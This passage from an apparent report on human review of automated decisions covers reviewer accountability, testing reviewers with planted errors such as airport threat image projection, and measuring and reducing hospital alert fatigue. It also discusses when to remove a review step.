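The provisions in the table place duties on organisations. Providers must design systems properly, and the organisations that use them must choose suitable reviewers and respect people's rights. Uber, not the members of its risk team, had to pay €584,000. But these provisions do not protect reviewers from their employers, or from other laws that may hold them responsible for their own mistakes.

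Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested a Black man because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the technology blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, so a detective would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches to avoid accusing the wrong person.

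Green holds the police chief and the companies more responsible than the detective, because the chief chose the system and the companies supplied it. This seems right, although it does not fully excuse a detective who could have seen that the match was wrong. A fair rule would consider what each of them knew and could have changed. The detective could have dropped one match, while the chief could have stopped using the software.

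Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that British and EU law pays too little attention to how people and software share the work. They distinguish between people who can only let the process continue or stop it, people who make one choice at the end, and people who exchange information with the software throughout. Car navigation, for example, can offer the driver one route to accept or refuse, let her pick from several, or prompt her for her preferences at each stage of the planning.

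Chiodo and colleagues see an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. If a caseworker makes the final choice between two options, it is clear who chose, but she may know little about how the software produced those options. If she and the software exchange information ten times, more of the reasoning is visible, but it is harder to tell whose contribution caused the harm. Records of each exchange could help a court establish what she knew and when. They would be less useful for deciding whether she had enough time to act on it, unless the employer had also recorded her workload.

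## How can an organisation test its reviewers and improve review?

Most organisations can easily find out how often their reviewers override the system and how long they spend on each case, but neither figure measures whether reviewers catch mistakes. An override rate counts good and bad overrides alike, and time spent on a case is also easy to misread.

A quick response to an alert isn't necessarily careless. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* describes an alert about treating sinus infections. Doctors took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge it, which is long enough to read a short piece of advice. The share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% when the alert ran silently to 30% when doctors could see it. Long review times can also mislead, because the reviewer may have left the file open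 during a phone call. Timing is most useful for showing that proper review was impossible, as with Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim.

### Second opinions and hidden scores

In a blind second review, another person decides a sample of the same cases without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's decision. This doubles the work on each sampled case and measures how much the result depends on who reviewed it. High agreement can be misleading when most cases get the same answer. Two reviewers who each approve 95% of cases at random will agree on 90.5% of them. Reviewers may also agree on a wrong answer if they read the same faulty record.

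The EDPS recommends a second reviewer as a permanent safeguard for critical decisions, working either after the first or in parallel. Parallel review is better for measurement because the second person can't defer to the first. A second reviewer can also weaken review if each person relies on the other, a risk Gaube and colleagues identified when they applied their oversight framework to a hiring process with two designated overseers.

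An organisation can also withhold the system's output in a random share of cases, as the Colorado child protection trial did, and compare what happens to people with and without it. This tests whether the output helps staff, but it can require many cases. If 3% of patients die without an alert and the alert would reduce this to 2.5%, a hospital needs about 17,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Withholding the alert also denies patients its benefit if it works.

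Staff may apply what they learn from visible scores to cases where the score is hidden, which would make the software look less useful than it is. The SCREEN sepsis trial reduced this problem by hiding alerts from whole wards, according to its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*. To find out whether reviewers improve on the software, the organisation also has to compare the software's original outputs and the reviewers' final decisions with the right answers, because withholding the output does not show this.

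### How many errors to plant

Finding the right answers is expensive. Suppose an office thinks a reviewer catches about 80% of the system's errors and wants to measure this to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. If *p* is the expected catch rate and *m* is the margin, the number of errors it needs is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*² = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 62

If 5% of outputs are wrong, the office must fully check about 1,240 cases to find 62 errors. If 1% are wrong, it must check about 6,200. Planting 62 errors avoids this search because the office already knows which cases are wrong. Narrowing the margin of error to five percentage points would take 246 errors. The office needs a separate set of results for each reviewer it wants to assess.

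Seeded errors measure only *c*, the share of wrong outputs a reviewer corrects, so a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%. The office also needs *f*, the share of right outputs the reviewer overrides, which it can estimate by fully checking the overridden cases. In 1,240 ordinary cases, Alice would override about 60 outputs, so the office would have to check only those 60. About 35 of them would have been right, and dividing 35 by the roughly 1,180 right outputs gives her an *f* of 3%.

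Someone also has to make sure that a planted error never takes effect. A fake deterioration alert could draw a response team away from a real patient, and a fake fraud flag on a real claim could delay money that someone needs for rent.

### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airports test their screeners with Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional bombs, guns and other weapons to the X-rays of roughly 1% to 4% of bags. If a screener reports one, the system displays a message that it was planted, and she inspects the bag again without it.

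Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. About 100 images per screener were enough to divide them roughly into better and worse performers. A score reliable enough to justify sending someone for retraining required 214 images on average. Both numbers are higher than 62 because the screeners' abilities were too similar for a margin of ten points to separate them.

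The scores also predicted how screeners did when undercover testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of catching the tester's item. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items, 79%, than of the fictional ones. An organisation can therefore use planted errors to compare reviewers, but reviewers may not catch real errors at the same rate.

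Some planted threats are easier to spot because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one image in six had a threat that lined up unnaturally with the items around it. They estimate that without this clue, screeners at the airport they studied would have missed 12.8% of the planted threats instead of 11.7%. That difference is small, but a benefits office that tested its staff with claims containing impossible birth dates could easily overestimate their ability to spot fraud by more.

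It is less clear that planted threats make screeners better. Screeners got better at detecting them over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, but they may have come to recognise the images, and the study had no comparison group without planted threats. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which newly trained screeners did better when threats were common, and the improvement lasted when threats became rare again. This is better evidence for short practice sessions with many errors to find than for planting a threat in 3% of bags, which leaves threats rare.

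Planted errors can also mislead reviewers. If the only threats a screener sees are fictional, she may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted image. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping undercover tests as well. A benefits office could similarly have a colleague submit a false claim through the ordinary application form.

### Measuring alert fatigue

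Hospitals often say they are fighting alert fatigue without measuring it. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), Ray, Wilson and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to doctors. They found only one that gave a rule for deciding whether fatigue is present, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. The most common measures in the reviews were the number of alerts and the rates at which doctors overrode or accepted them. Only three reviews reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

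Without a better measure, a hospital can easily try to fix the wrong problem. If doctors dismiss every kind of alert at a similarly high rate, fatigue is a plausible explanation. If they wrongly dismiss mainly one kind, they may have misunderstood it, and a clearer message could help more than fewer alerts would.

Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a statistically significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other causes such as a busy season. They acknowledge nobody has yet validated this measure. A hospital that has used an alert for years may have no baseline from before staff grew tired of it.

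Hospitals should track responses to correct alerts separately, because the overall rate of appropriate responses can stay high even when staff dismiss every alert. In the earlier hospital example, 7.5% of alerts were correct, so dismissal was the appropriate response to the other 92.5%. If staff who had responded perfectly became so tired that they dismissed everything, their rate would fall only from 100% to 92.5%, although they would no longer help any of the patients the software correctly flagged.

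### Fewer alerts, or better ones?

The simplest remedy hospitals have tried for excessive alerts is to remove the least useful ones. Gunma University Hospital in Japan removed two types of prescription alert, which had appeared about 13,000 times a month. Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, conclude that this did not significantly change what doctors prescribed. However, one of the alerts had warned doctors when they prescribed seven or more drugs, and the share of such prescriptions rose by about half a percentage point after its removal (p = 0.01). The researchers saw no related harm to patients, and removing the alerts may well have been worthwhile. The main reason to remove alerts is to get doctors to pay more attention to those that remain, but the researchers did not test whether this happened.

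Sorting alerts by severity makes the serious ones stand out without removing the less important ones. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues, using data from 2004. At the hospital that sorted alerts by severity, doctors accepted all of the most severe drug interaction warnings, compared with 34% at the hospital that did not. The hospitals may have differed in other ways. An acceptance rate of 100% also suggests that the software may have prevented doctors from overriding these warnings, in which case the figure reflects that restriction rather than better judgement.

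A third approach is to replace pop-up alerts with something that does not interrupt. At the University of Rochester Medical Center in New York State, a pop-up told staff to order infection precautions for patients who might have COVID. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* describes three successive changes:

| Change | Alerts | Symptomatic inpatients with precautions ordered |
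|---|---|---|
| Original pop-up | 8,206 a week | 23% |
| Added a "Not on Care Team" button | Rose, because the alert kept coming back | No improvement reported |
| Required two symptoms instead of one | Fell | 14% |
| Replaced the pop-up outside outpatient clinics with an order form that included the precautions | 1,449 a week | 61% |

Raising the threshold reduced the burden on staff but also seems to have reduced the benefit to patients. The order form did better on both. COVID was changing during the study and the hospital had no comparison group, so other causes may explain part of the improvement.

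*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of two ways to tell staff at neurology clinics that a patient had a raised risk of attempting suicide. Clinicians decided to assess the patient in 42% of 289 visits with a pop-up, but in only 4% of 307 visits with a passive alert, which was an icon in the patient's record. They documented an assessment in only about half of the cases where they had said they would do one. The trial does not show that the pop-up prevented harm, because neither group had any recorded suicide attempts in the following month.

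The two passive designs required very different amounts of effort from clinicians. In Rochester, the precautions appeared on the order automatically when a doctor requested a COVID test and marked the patient as symptomatic. In the suicide trial, a clinician had to notice the icon, hover over it and decide to take further action. A hospital should therefore build routine actions into forms that staff already use, and save pop-ups for serious warnings that few patients trigger. The suicide alert applied to only 8% of visits, so clinicians had less chance to tire of it.

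Studies without random assignment probably make alert designs look better than they are. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that alerts improved prescribing in eight of 13 randomised trials, but in 50 of 56 studies that compared results over time. Only three of the trials reported what happened to patients. Two found a benefit, and the third ended early because of unintended consequences.

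### Time, colleagues and extra information

Remedies for reviewers who accept too much have less field evidence behind them, though protected time has some. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of airport screeners whose detection of planted threats began to fall after ten minutes when their workload was high, and then fell faster. Breaks improve performance in many attention tasks, and screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied changed position about every 20 minutes. A fraud reviewer who reads files may tire more slowly than someone watching a conveyor belt, so an office should measure how quickly its own reviewers' performance declines before it copies that schedule.

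The evidence for group discussion is weaker, because neither of the child protection studies with team meetings tested it directly. Participants in the workshops run by Faas and colleagues wanted to exchange views with other reviewers. That is a reason to try it, but it doesn't show that discussion improves decisions.

Better evidence supports giving reviewers information the system lacks. The Colorado teams and the Allegheny County hotline workers both had such information and seem to have used it well, though neither study isolated its effect. An office could measure that effect cheaply by giving reviewers an extra document, such as recent payslips, in a random half of flagged claims and comparing how many planted errors they catch with and without it.

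### Changing which cases reviewers see

Even Alice could be useful if she reviewed only the cases the system is least sure about. Suppose the system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong, and 40 of those errors are among the 200 cases it is least sure about. If Alice reviews only those 200, 20% of her cases are wrong instead of 5%. Her review then reduces errors if she is more than four times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one, and she is 13 times as likely. At her usual rates, she would correct 16 errors and add about five. She would also have five times as long for each case.

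This assumes that Alice does as well on difficult cases as on ordinary ones. It also leaves ten errors in the 800 cases she never sees. The EDPS proposes that welfare software should pass a case to a person when, for example, income records disagree, but warns that systems often fail to detect cases they cannot handle reliably. An organisation that uses this approach therefore has to keep checking some of the cases the system rates as high-confidence.

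An organisation may have to check many low-scored cases to find one that the system missed. In the hospital example, 20 of the 8,930 patients without an alert were deteriorating, or about one in 450. A random check of 300 would find none of them about half the time. Even if it found none, as many as 1% of the patients without an alert, or 89 people, could still be deteriorating. The hospital could find more of them by checking more patients just below the alert threshold, while still checking a few with very low scores. DWP already mixes random low-risk requests into its reviewers' work, so checking low-scored cases is practical at a large scale.

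The EDPS adds that such checks often come too late for the person concerned, and that people outside the sample get no protection. An organisation therefore has to use what it learns to correct similar cases. If a check finds that the software misread one claimant's income, staff should search for everyone else with the same type of payslip.

### Reasons for agreeing

Where staff must explain only their disagreements, an organisation could also ask for reasons when they agree. If the official with 40 cases a day had to spend six minutes explaining every decision, agreeing would no longer save her time, but she would finish only about 27 cases. If she had to explain only a random tenth of her cases, whatever she decided, agreeing would still save her no time and she would finish 38.

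This idea comes from reasoning about incentives, not from a field trial. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that requiring doctors to justify overriding severe alerts has proved feasible at single sites. That rule is meant to discourage doctors from disagreeing with the alert, which makes sense for a severe allergy warning but much less for a fraud flag. Reviewers can also start giving reasons as a formality, so somebody has to read a sample of what they write.

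### Changes that no single reviewer can see

Suppose the system's error rate rises from 5% to 8%. A reviewer who handles 100 cases will see about eight errors instead of five, if she catches them all, and could easily attribute the difference to chance. A manager with the results of 1,000 fully checked cases will see about 80 errors instead of 50, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. The manager can also compare error rates between groups of claimants to detect discrimination that looks harmless in any one file.

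Gaube and colleagues call this "systemic" oversight and distinguish it from the real-time review of individual outputs. They propose giving the job to people who can retrain or redesign the system, and letting front-line reviewers report problems to them. The proposal fits the heart-sound experiment, in which few participants noticed that the AI had become worse. Whether a monitoring team does better will depend on what it tries to improve. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* found that administrators counted an alert as successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety events. Clinicians wanted alerts to change how they treated patients. A team that used only the administrators' standard could therefore report success even if clinicians dismissed every alert.

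### When to remove the reviewer

Removing a review step is sometimes better than trying to fix it. If Alice spends five minutes on each of 10,000 cases, her employer pays for 833 hours of work, and her review adds 85 errors. The same hours would allow a 20-minute conversation with each of 2,500 people who think the system treated them wrongly. Removing the step would also stop the organisation from telling people that a person had checked their case when the check was worthless.

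The organisation should first find out why review isn't working. Reviewers may do well once they have the payslips they lacked, or five minutes per case instead of 27 seconds. The organisation can test this by giving some reviewers better conditions and comparing their results, much as Green wants agencies to test people and algorithms together before adoption. In the EU, the law may forbid a fully automated decision, in which case the organisation has to fix the review or stop automating.

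A reviewer who cannot affect the result provides very little accountability and may simply take the blame for other people's choices, so accountability is a weak reason to keep such review. It would be more honest to name the manager who chose the software and set its threshold, and to give people someone who can hear their case and change the decision. Because an appeal is a weaker safeguard for those who never complain, the organisation should contact a person before any decision that would stop their income takes effect, even if routine review of the file has proved useless.

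Staff could also lose the skills they would need if the software failed. The evidence for this from colonoscopy is mixed, but a reviewer who clicks "approve" all day gets little practice. An organisation could have people decide a random 5% of cases without the software, which would preserve some skill and provide a regular comparison between people and the software. Where the software is clearly safer, as it might be for some diagnoses, staff should practise on old cases instead.

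The strongest objection is that conditions change, so a review step that adds nothing this year may be the only thing that stops a serious failure next year. Tests with ordinary errors won't measure its value in an emergency. Random checks are a slow replacement, since at 100 a month an office would need ten months to collect the 1,000 results in the example above. A sudden fault, such as software that starts flagging every claim, is easier to catch by automatically monitoring the daily number of flags, provided someone on duty has the authority to switch the system off.

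An organisation can limit the risk of removing review by first removing it from a random tenth of cases. It would then fully check a sample of cases from both groups, and restore review if the unreviewed decisions were worse.
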